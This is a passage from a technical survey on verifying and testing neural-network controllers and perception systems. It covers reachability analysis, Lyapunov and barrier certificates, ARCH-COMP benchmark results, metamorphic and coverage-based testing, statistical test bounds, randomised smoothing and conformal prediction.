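George and colleagues developed TorchLean to avoid such mismatches. Developers define a network once in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. They can then use the same definition to run the network, train it and prove properties of it. The definition works with exact numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so developers can specify which arithmetic a theorem covers. Lean also rejects a network if the sizes of its layers do not match.

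TorchLean includes interval bounds and CROWN, and can check certificates from external verifiers against the network's definition. Users therefore have to trust Lean's small proof-checking core, but not the verifier that produced a certificate. They also have to make sure that the theorem expresses the requirement they care about.

TorchLean can also run networks on a GPU, but its proofs do not cover the GPU code, which the developers label an unverified interface. A theorem about 32-bit arithmetic therefore applies to a GPU only if the GPU rounds and orders its operations as the definition assumes.

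## Verifying a controller together with the system it steers

A proof about a network covers one calculation at a time, but a controller repeats its calculation many times, and small errors can add up. Suppose every acceleration command that a network gives a car is within 0.1 m/s² of the right one. If all the errors point in the same direction, the car can be up to 5 centimetres out of position after one second and 5 metres after ten. The controller may also correct such errors, because it receives the new position and speed at every step. Proving a property of the network alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the vehicle is safe.

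### Collisions despite proven properties

Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain head-on encounters. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the same networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

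They searched backwards from all near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude. They divided these into 1,267,200 sets of states. For each set, they calculated which states one second earlier could have led there, and kept those in which the networks would give the advice that leads there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which an encounter begins. To find out what a network advises, they rounded its inputs to a grid and ran it on the grid points, so they didn't need a proof about the network itself.

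The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also caused collisions. In one case, a faster intruder approaches from behind, and the system turns its own aircraft back into the intruder's path as it is moving out of the way. Random simulation finds such cases only occasionally. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, it produced about one collision in every 14 batches of 1.5 million encounters.

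Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. With the original networks, they found a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof has a gap because it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross a zone 1,000 feet wide in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets to include the motion between checks would close this gap.

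### The control loop

Engineers call the physical system that a controller steers the plant. Its state x might contain a car's position and speed, and differential equations describe how the state changes under a command u:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

At fixed intervals, a sampler measures the state and passes it to the network. The network calculates a command, which stays constant until the next measurement.

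Whether a controller meets its specification can depend on how often it updates its command. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools for verifying a neural network controller together with the system it steers, using 12 benchmarks. One benchmark requires a pendulum to swing into a given range within half a second. Three tools proved this for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and in that model the pendulum arrives too late.

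### Reachability analysis step by step

Reachability analysis encloses all the states that the system can enter. The adaptive cruise control benchmark shows how it works. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration, and the car in front suddenly brakes. The starting ranges are:

| | Own car | Lead car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 10 to 11 m | 90 to 110 m |
| Speed | 30 to 30.2 m/s | 32 to 32.2 m/s |
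| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

For 5 seconds, the gap between the cars must be at least 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the speed of the own car. At the start, the gap is at least 90 − 11 = 79 m and the required distance is at most 10 + 1.4 · 30.2 = 52.28 m. The acceleration a of each car follows its command c with a short delay:

da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The last term represents air resistance. The lead car's command is −2 m/s², and the network chooses the other one every 0.1 seconds. The analysis goes like this:

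1. Start with the set of possible states. The gap is between 79 and 100 m, and the lead car is 1.8 to 2.2 m/s faster.
2. Bound the network's output for all these states, for example with CROWN or zonotopes.
3. Enclose the motion of both cars over the next 0.1 seconds for every command within these bounds. The own car moves about 3.00 to 3.02 m and the lead car 3.20 to 3.22 m, so the gap grows to between 79.18 and 100.22 m.
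4. Check whether any enclosed state violates the requirement, including states in the middle of the period.
5. If none does, use the states at the end of the period as the new starting set and return to step 2.

After 50 rounds without a violation, the tool has proved the property for the full 5 seconds. In step 3, several tools use Taylor models, which describe the motion with a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval that contains the remaining error.

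An overlap between the enclosure and the unsafe set may be a false alarm, so the tools also simulate individual runs to look for a real violation. CORA then confirms a violating run with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation contains numerical errors.

All four tools proved the cruise control property. immrax took 0.12 seconds, again with continuous feedback, and the others took between 0.5 and 3.2 seconds. A rough calculation shows that the property is not very demanding. If the controlled car kept its speed, the gap would still be about 67 m after 5 seconds. The proof mainly rules out the network accelerating the car at the wrong moment. A constant command of +2 m/s² would leave a gap of about 47 m, and the car would then need more than 64 m.

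### How the enclosures grow

Each round starts from an enclosure that is already slightly too large, so the errors accumulate. For example, if a system has one state variable x, the controller is u = −0.5x and the next state is x + u, each step halves x. But if x lies between −1 and 1, interval bounds only show that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next state seems to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the enclosure reaches from about −58 to 58, while the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001.

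Splitting the starting set into pieces helps because narrower sets lose less precision. In this example, a tool needs 58 pieces to show that x stays between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The width of each piece still grows by half at every step, so 20 steps require more than 3,300 pieces. With two such variables, ten steps require 58² = 3,364 pieces.

Better set shapes address the cause of the growth. A zonotope keeps the relation u = −0.5x, so the tool calculates x + u = 0.5x exactly. With a real network, each undecided ReLU still adds an error, but usually a much smaller one. Zonotopes also help when a set rotates, because they can turn with it. An upright box that encloses another box turned by 45 degrees is 41% wider, so after eight such turns it is 16 times as wide as the original box, although the real set is back where it began. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also have curved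 sides.

Tools can also enclose several control periods at once. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes concrete analysis, which starts each step from the previous enclosure, from symbolic analysis, which encodes several steps together. Symbolic analysis preserves relations between the steps but requires a larger calculation. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that an exact description of the reachable set grows with the total number of undecided ReLUs over all steps. If each step has 100 undecided ReLUs, the total is 1,000 after ten steps. The method therefore limits how many ReLUs it treats exactly and encloses the rest in triangles.

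### Which benchmarks the tools can solve

ARCH-COMP is not a ranking, but since 2023 the organisers have run all tools on the same hardware, so the running times are roughly comparable. These are some of the 2026 results that Sasaki and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
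| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |
| CartPole | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result |

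Much of the running time comes from splitting the starting set into pieces. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor. For robot navigation, it needed 640 with the ordinarily trained controller but only 25 with a controller trained on sets of states instead of single points.

Spacecraft docking and the full version of CartPole remain unsolved. In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that increases with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this non-linear requirement. The worst corner of the starting set also has a speed of 0.396 m/s against a limit of 0.403 m/s, so even a slightly loose enclosure violates the requirement. JuliaReach could prove the property with half the range of starting velocities.

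In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole and bring it almost to rest within 8 seconds. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof for the required 10 seconds covers 500 control steps, ten times as many as for cruise control. CORA succeeded only after reducing every starting range to 40% of its width.

The organisers used the same benchmarks in 2025, when the tool NNV also took part. The tools that returned in 2026 proved or refuted essentially the same properties as before. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

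### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers 5 seconds of cruise control does not establish what happens after that. To cover unlimited time, engineers look for a certificate, a function of the state whose values show that the system stays safe or reaches its target. The main advantage is that a verifier only has to check one step at a time, so its errors do not accumulate.

A Lyapunov function V resembles the energy of a swinging pendulum that friction gradually slows down. Let g(x) be the state one control period after x, and let x* be the target state. The conditions are

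V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x
V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), with κ between 0 and 1

With κ = 0.1, V falls to at most about 0.5% of its initial value within 50 steps, so the state approaches the target. In the example with x + u = 0.5x, V(x) = x² works because each step reduces it by 75%.

The conditions often hold only near the target, so engineers also have to show that the system doesn't leave the region where they hold. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* combines both tasks. For a box B around the target and a limit ρ, the verifier checks that every x in B satisfies

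V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) and g(x) is in B

If the system starts in B with V below ρ, V is still below ρ after one step and the state is still in B. The same argument applies to every later step. The tutorial extends this to disturbances such as wind. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V in each step, V stays below ρ as long as ν/κ is smaller than ρ. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, for example, disturbances can never push V from below 0.5 to above it, since 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5.

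A barrier function h shows that a system avoids unsafe states without requiring it to settle anywhere. It is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. Wherever h is not negative, it must also satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0

The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. For a robot that can stop instantly, h can simply be the distance to a wall. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 m/s from 10 m away, but only at 0.5 m/s from 1 m away. A car needs room to brake, so its function could be

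h = d − v²/(2b)

where d is the distance, v the speed and b the strongest possible deceleration. At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², h reaches zero 40 m from the wall, and from then on the car must brake as hard as it can.

Some proofs show only that a suitable command exists in every state, not that a particular controller will choose it. For example, a car may always be able to brake in time while the network controlling it fails to do so. *LLM2Cert* (2026), in which a language model proposes certificates and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them, distinguishes between these two kinds of proof.

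### Verifying a learned certificate

For complicated systems, engineers often can't find a certificate by hand, so they train a second network to act as V or h. Training tests the conditions only at sampled states, and the certificate could violate them elsewhere. The verifier therefore checks the controller, the plant and the certificate together as one function. α,β-CROWN, for instance, applies branch and bound to V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) over the box. If it finds a counterexample, developers add it to the training data, retrain and check again. A successful proof is valid regardless of how they obtained the certificate.

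Close to the target, V and its decrease both approach zero, so even a tiny error in the bounds can prevent a proof. For systems in continuous time, the tutorial therefore leaves out a small region around the target and proves that the system enters this region and stays there, but not that it comes to rest exactly at the target.

Barrier functions made of ReLUs pose another problem, because they have kinks at which the usual derivative does not exist. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when such a function is a valid barrier, so the method can also show that a proposed barrier is invalid. An invalid barrier doesn't prove the controller is unsafe, since another barrier might still work.

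General-purpose solvers can also check certificates. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used the solver dReal to confirm the Lyapunov conditions for a neural controller throughout a region of states. The α,β-CROWN tutorial argues that such solvers typically scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs.

### Plant models, state variables and cameras

All these proofs assume that the equations for the plant are right. In ARCH-COMP's VerticalCAS benchmark, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. In one encounter, the pilot's aircraft descends at 22.5 feet per second towards an intruder about 130 feet below. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft avoids a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration. They found a violation if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the two aircraft closer together. The networks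 are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of the assumption about the pilot.

Engineers can represent an uncertain quantity as a range instead of a single value, but wider ranges make the reachable sets grow faster. They also have to compare the model with the real system. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, until tests on a physical test bed revealed limitations of the hardware. If a proof covers only some conditions, a monitor can switch to a safe controller when the vehicle leaves those conditions.

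The number of state variables limits the methods even when the model is accurate. The ARCH-COMP controllers have up to 12 inputs and no more than 1,000 neurons. Dividing the range of each of 12 variables into ten parts produces a trillion boxes. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses GPUs to speed up branch and bound for learned certificates, but states that proofs can still become infeasible as the number of state variables grows.

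A camera adds thousands of inputs, and no equation gives the image it will record in a given state. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a surrogate, a generative model that produces an image from the vehicle's state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that calculating the image adds an error at every control step. Its method uses a few simulations to estimate where splitting the set of starting states would most clearly separate the controller's actions, and splits the set there.

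The same state can lead to different images, for instance in different light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) represents this variation with additional inputs to the surrogate. The verifier bounds all images that the surrogate can produce from the current states, then the controller's commands and finally the next states. As with single images, the proof covers only what the surrogate can produce. In a closed loop, one image that the surrogate cannot produce can cause the controller to steer the vehicle into a state outside the enclosure. The proof then no longer applies, even if the surrogate can produce all later images.

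## Testing and statistical guarantees

Developers can test a network on real camera images without defining the set of possible images or building a surrogate for the camera. They run the network and compare its output with the right answer. This works for networks of any size, but somebody has to know the right answer, and even a long series of successful tests covers only a tiny part of the images a camera can record.

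### Tests without a written answer

Testers call the source of correct answers an oracle. For conventional software, it usually comes from the requirements. A pedestrian detector instead depends on people labelling each image by hand, so a new image has no correct answer to test against until someone labels it.

Metamorphic testing replaces the missing answer with a relation between the answers for two inputs. *DeepRoad* (2018) explains the idea with the sine function. Few people know the sine of 0.7, but anyone can check whether a program returns the same number with the opposite sign for −0.7. In general, if a change a to the input should cause a change b in the output, the test checks whether

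f(a(x)) = b(f(x))

If this equation fails, the program is wrong for at least one of the two inputs, even if nobody knows which.

For a network that steers a car, a might add fog to an image, and the steering angle should stay about the same. *DeepTest* (2017) applied this to three networks from a competition organised by the education company Udacity. The tool brightened, blurred, shifted and rotated images and added rain or fog. Because several steering angles can be safe, the researchers did not require identical outputs. They accepted the angle θ′ for a changed image if

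(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ is the human driver's angle for the original image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. With λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 violations. The researchers inspected them and judged 130 to be false alarms. When they retrained one network with some of the foggy and rainy images, its mean squared error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10.

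A relation can also require the output to change. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the rule that a car should slow down when day turns to night. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive such rules from traffic regulations, so testers don't have to write them all themselves.

When the right answer for a test input is unknown, testers can also compare several networks built for the same task. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) searched for images on which such networks disagree. One driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. This method misses errors that all the networks share, which are likely if developers trained them on similar data.

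### Where metamorphic tests go wrong

Some changes to an image also change the right answer. If a tester rotates a road image by 30 degrees, the original steering angle may no longer be correct. *DeepTest* therefore left out simple changes that raised the network's average error too much. But this filter also removes harmless changes that the network handles badly, which are the ones testers want to find.

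Generative models make the problem worse because they can change what an image shows. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), people judged generated images. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 studies, the images were often valid, but many no longer matched their original label. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) restricts generated changes to the operational design domain. This excludes irrelevant conditions but does not guarantee that the label stays correct.

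The number of reported errors also depends heavily on the tolerance. For the simple changes in *DeepTest*, such as blurring, one setting of the filter gave these results:

| Tolerance λ | Reported violations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 |
| 5 | 330 |
| 10 | 3 |

For a network with a mean squared error of 0.06, λ = 5 allows a deviation of √0.3, or about 0.55. On the scale used, 1 stands for 25 degrees, so the network can be almost 14 degrees off and still pass. A strict tolerance causes false alarms instead. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) notes that requiring identical detections produces many of them, because the boxes around detected objects shift slightly.

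Many violations can come from only a few different faults. Of the 6,339 violations, 4,112 came from one network in fog. A detector that misses the same pedestrian with and without fog passes the test if testers compare only its two outputs, without a label.

### Neuron coverage

Even with an oracle, testers need to know whether they have tested enough. Code coverage is no help for a network, as Pei and colleagues confirmed: for most of the networks they examined, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the units that compute the weighted sums. They proposed neuron coverage instead:

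coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold t. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares this measure with statement coverage, since tests should activate every neuron at least once, just as they should run every statement at least once.

The analogy is weak because a neuron does not implement a requirement. In Bollig's second network, the inputs 3 and 2 make all three hidden ReLUs and the output positive. This one test reaches full neuron coverage for t = 0, but its output of 3.049 is almost right, so it does not reveal the large error for the inputs −5 and −3.

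Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the measure on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for creating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activity in more neurons. With different settings, they generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, then checked whether suites with higher coverage were better. They obtained 64 results for each of three qualities:

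| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more defects | 2 | 33 |
| Contains more natural images | 1 | 44 |
| Produces a more even mix of predictions | 3 | 21 |

The defects in this experiment were successful adversarial attacks, so the result does not necessarily apply to ordinary errors. However, Guo and colleagues cite another study that found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and errors on natural images. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the tools' early success in finding errors probably came from their search for adversarial examples rather than from high coverage.

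Some evidence supports coverage-guided testing. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that it exposed fewer defects than gradient-based attacks, but that retraining on the attack images did not repair the defects found by coverage-guided testing. The two methods therefore seem to find different weaknesses.

### What has replaced it

No single measure has replaced neuron coverage. One prominent successor, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary over the tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the outputs 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the first two tests.

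NLC's developers avoid this by counting a test only if it raises the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the example, the result is 62.5 if the outputs 5 and −5 come first, because all four tests then count, and 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

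Other methods help decide which images people should label first. Uncertainty-based selection picks the images the network is least sure about, such as one to which it assigns a 51% probability of containing a pedestrian. Guo and colleagues cite two comparisons in which this worked better than coverage, and one from 2024 in which selecting images by how unusual the network's internal activity was did even better. Uncertainty-based selection is likely to miss errors that the network makes with high confidence. Developers also can't use the selected images to estimate an overall error rate, because the selection favours difficult images.

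*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of faults, and instead examined how much the test images differ from one another. Such measures depend less on the network's structure. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend adding structure-independent measures, since structural ones can take a lot of computation to recalculate every time developers change the network.

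### Covering the operating conditions

Testers can also measure how much of the operational design domain their tests cover. Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical, because ten conditions with four values each, such as four levels of rain, already have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

Combinatorial testing usually requires only that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. With three conditions of two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

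| Test | Light | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | near |
| 2 | day | rain | far |
| 3 | night | dry | far |
| 4 | night | rain | near |

Each light condition occurs with each kind of weather and with each distance, and each kind of weather occurs with each distance. The ten conditions above form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720 combinations. A single test covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

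The table contains no distant pedestrian on a rainy night, so a failure that requires all three conditions would go unnoticed. Testers can also cover triples, but this takes more tests. In either case, one image per combination shows very little, because rainy nights differ in ways not covered by the listed conditions. Input Domain Coverage, a method that Kim and colleagues describe, therefore learns from the images which characteristics to combine. It correlates strongly with fault detection, but a learned characteristic may not correspond to anything an engineer would recognise, such as rain.

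### Searching for failures in simulation

Testers can look for dangerous situations systematically in a simulator. Search-based falsification gives each simulated run a score that is positive if the system meets its requirement and negative if it does not. It then changes the conditions to lower the score.

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s when a pedestrian steps onto the road. The score is the distance left between them when the car has stopped. On a dry road, the car brakes at 6 m/s², and on a wet one at 4 m/s². The network needs half a second to detect the pedestrian, but a full second when the sun is low. A search might go like this:

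| Run | Distance to the pedestrian | Road | Sun | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 m | dry | high | 18.8 m |
| 2 | 45 m | wet | high | 9.4 m |
| 3 | 45 m | wet | low | 1.9 m |
| 4 | 43 m | wet | low | −0.1 m |

In run 4, the car hits the pedestrian. With only "passed" or "failed" as feedback, the first three runs would have given the search no direction.

Testers often express requirements about a whole run in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the gap is always at least 10 metres". The score for this requirement is the smallest gap during the run minus 10 metres.

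*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) combines falsification with reachability analysis. It deals with ordinary control software and uses a neural network to model the physical system. A program with three branches can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths over ten control steps. The method bounds the score for whole groups of paths, discards every group whose score is certain to be positive, and concentrates the search on the rest. In two case studies, a water tank and a car engine, this sped up the search by up to 98.27%.

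A system may still be unsafe even if falsification finds no failures. When it does find some, the share of runs that fail does not measure how often the system fails in use. Suppose half of all simulated runs take place in fog, 3% of the fog runs fail, and all other runs succeed. The failure rate in simulation is then 1.5%. If fog occurs in 1% of real driving, the estimated failure rate in use is 0.03%.

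All of these results also depend on how realistic the simulator is. *DeepTest* used Photoshop filters to create rain and fog, and acknowledges that real raindrops and sunlight may look different. A network can fail on a simulated image because of an artificial texture, or succeed because the simulated pedestrian has unusually sharp edges. Even images that look real to people may not be realistic enough, since adversarial examples show that a network can respond differently to two images that people can't tell apart.

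Engineers can recreate some simulated scenes on a test track and compare the network's outputs in both settings. Suppose that in 2% of all scenes, the network would fail on the road but not in the simulator. Then engineers couldn't conclude, even from a million simulated runs without a failure, that the real failure probability is below 1 in 1,000.

### How many tests a claim needs

Random samples from real operation can support a claim about the failure rate. Let p be the probability that the system fails in one test. The probability that it passes n independent tests is

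(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers want to claim that p is below some limit p₀. With 95% confidence, a series of tests without a failure must have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if p were p₀ or higher:

(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀)

For p₀ = 0.001, this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so testers need 2,995 tests. For small p₀, the number of tests is close to 3/p₀.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
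|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These numbers apply only if no test fails. If testers plan to accept one failure, they need about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995.

When failures can occur at any time, engineers use a failure rate r per hour. If the rate is constant, the probability of T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r, T must be at least 2.996/r. Civil aviation commonly aims for fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, and demonstrating this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for 342,000 years. A million cars could collect these hours in 125 days of continuous driving, but they would be on the road before anyone knew whether they were safe enough.

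The 95% means that if the failure probability were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most one in 20 such test series would pass. It is not the probability that the system is safe, because the randomness comes from the selection of the tests.

Adding a second, different component can reduce the number of tests needed. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 in 1,000 obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss only 1 in a million. Testers would then need about 3,000 tests of each sensor instead of 3 million of the combination. But if the radar misses 10% of the obstacles that the camera misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, both miss 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as many. Proving that the errors are independent can take as many tests as testing the combination directly.

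### How the assumptions break

The calculation assumes that the tests are representative of real operation. Suppose developers test only by day, but 10% of driving is at night, when the network fails in 5% of situations. Even if it never fails by day, its overall failure probability is 0.5%, five times the limit of 1 in 1,000, and more daytime tests would not reveal this.

The tests must also be independent. A camera that records 30 images per second produces 2,995 images in about 100 seconds, but if they all show the same street, they provide little more information than a few tests. If the 2,995 images come from 100 scenes and the images within each scene are almost identical, they support only the claim that the network fails in less than about 3% of scenes.

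Finally, test results apply only as long as the system and its surroundings stay the same. Retraining produces a different network, so testers have to test it again. They need new images for this, because developers who correct the errors found in a test have fitted the network to that test's images. Trying many versions is risky even with new images each time. If 20 versions all fail in exactly 1 in 1,000 cases, the chance that at least one of them passes 2,995 tests without a failure is 64%. Developers who release that version and report only its results would overstate its reliability. Changes outside the network matter too, such as a scratched lens or the arrival of electric scooters on the roads.

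Wrong labels can also undermine the claim. If the people labelling the test data overlook the same distant pedestrians as the network, the test counts the network's errors as successes.

### Randomised smoothing

Failure-free tests provide no evidence of how a classifier handles deliberate changes to an image. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against small changes, using random samples instead of bounds on the network's ReLUs. It turns a classifier f into another classifier, g. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to every pixel value many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

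Let p be the probability that f returns the most frequent class, and suppose it is above one half. Then g returns the same class for every image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

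The formula comes from the worst possible classifier, in which a flat boundary separates the images that f assigns to the class from all others. If 99% of the noisy copies lie on the class's side, x is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the boundary. If an attacker moves x this distance straight towards the boundary, x lands on it and the probability falls to 50%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from statistics, shows that with the same p, no other shape of boundary makes the probability fall faster.

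Nobody knows p exactly, so developers estimate a lower limit from samples. If f returns the same class for all 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, since 0.9931¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.001. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.91.

Only the noise is random in this guarantee. The image x is fixed, and the attacker may choose any change within the radius. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that the noisy copies were misleading by chance. If developers certify 10,000 images, they can expect up to ten of the certificates to be wrong.

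How much a radius covers depends on the size of the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 around a small photograph with 3,072 values includes every image in which each value differs by up to 5 of 255 brightness steps. For an image with 150,528 values, the same radius allows less than one step per value if all values change equally, but it still allows a single value to change over its entire range.

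The guarantee applies to g, not to the original network f. A car would therefore have to run f on many noisy copies of each image. With 1,000 copies and 30 images per second, this means 30,000 runs per second. Developers can use fewer copies in operation, but this increases the risk of returning the wrong class. Noise with σ = 0.5 also hides much of an image, which makes the classifier less accurate. Less noise preserves more detail but gives a smaller guaranteed radius.

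### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a network's output. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Developers collect n new examples with known distances, called the calibration set, and calculate the network's error for each. They sort the errors and choose the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the share of cases in which the margin may be too small. With 99 examples and α = 0.05, they choose the 95th smallest error. If it is 1.8 metres and the network estimates 20 metres for a new image, the result is a range from 18.2 to 21.8 metres. This range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 95%.

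If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of these it is no larger than the chosen margin. This holds for any network, however large or inaccurate, although an inaccurate one gets a wide margin. For a classifier, the method returns a set of classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist".

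Both the calibration examples and the new example are random. Once developers have fixed the calibration set, the actual probability may be above or below 95%. It typically differs by about 2 percentage points with 99 calibration examples, and by less than one with 999.

The 95% is also an average over all situations. If 10% of driving takes place at night, the range could always be right by day and wrong half the time at night, and the average would still be 95% (0.9 · 100% + 0.1 · 50%). Developers can calibrate separately for day and night, but they then need enough examples of each.

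The method still involves large numbers, like those in the previous calculation. To guarantee that a margin is too small in at most 1 in 1,000 cases, developers need at least 999 calibration examples, and for 1 in a billion they need almost a billion. The order of the examples must also not matter, so developers cannot treat successive video images as separate examples. If it begins to snow and the calibration set contains no snow, the guarantee no longer holds.

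### Comparison with proof

| Evidence | What is random | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free tests | the selection of test situations | the average failure rate in similar situations |
| Randomised smoothing | the noise added to one fixed image | every change to that image within the radius |
| Conformal prediction | the calibration examples and the new input | the average share of correct ranges or sets |
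| Proof | nothing | every input in the input set |

Statistical methods scale much better than formal verification because they only have to run the network. Current verifiers leave many queries unresolved even for vision transformers with fewer than 100,000 parameters. Randomised smoothing and conformal prediction work the same way for a network a thousand times as large, since they don't depend on its weights or on how many ReLUs are undecided. For ACAS Xu, however, a sampling method would be a poor choice, because several verifiers settle every query in the verification competition with a proof or a counterexample.

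Some verifiers now offer both proofs and statistical guarantees. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV's statistical mode is based on conformal prediction. In the 2025 competition, counterexamples from other tools contradicted some of NNV's claimed proofs on CIFAR-100. If these claims came from the statistical mode, the guarantees may still have been correct. They would mean that a random input from the input set almost certainly satisfies the property, which allows for a few inputs that violate it.

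The difference can be enormous when there are many inputs. In the first section's example, an attacker can raise a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs by 5. If a rise of 1 is enough to change the decision, and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the probability that the decision changes is below 10⁻⁸⁶. No realistic number of random samples would reveal this weakness, but an attacker can calculate the necessary input changes from the weights in a single step.

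## Monitors and fallback controllers in operation

A pedestrian-detection network is too large for current verifiers, and no manufacturer can test one for billions of hours. Engineers can instead use the network unverified and let a simpler program override it. They then have to prove that this program keeps the system safe and takes over in time. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it remains valid when developers retrain it.

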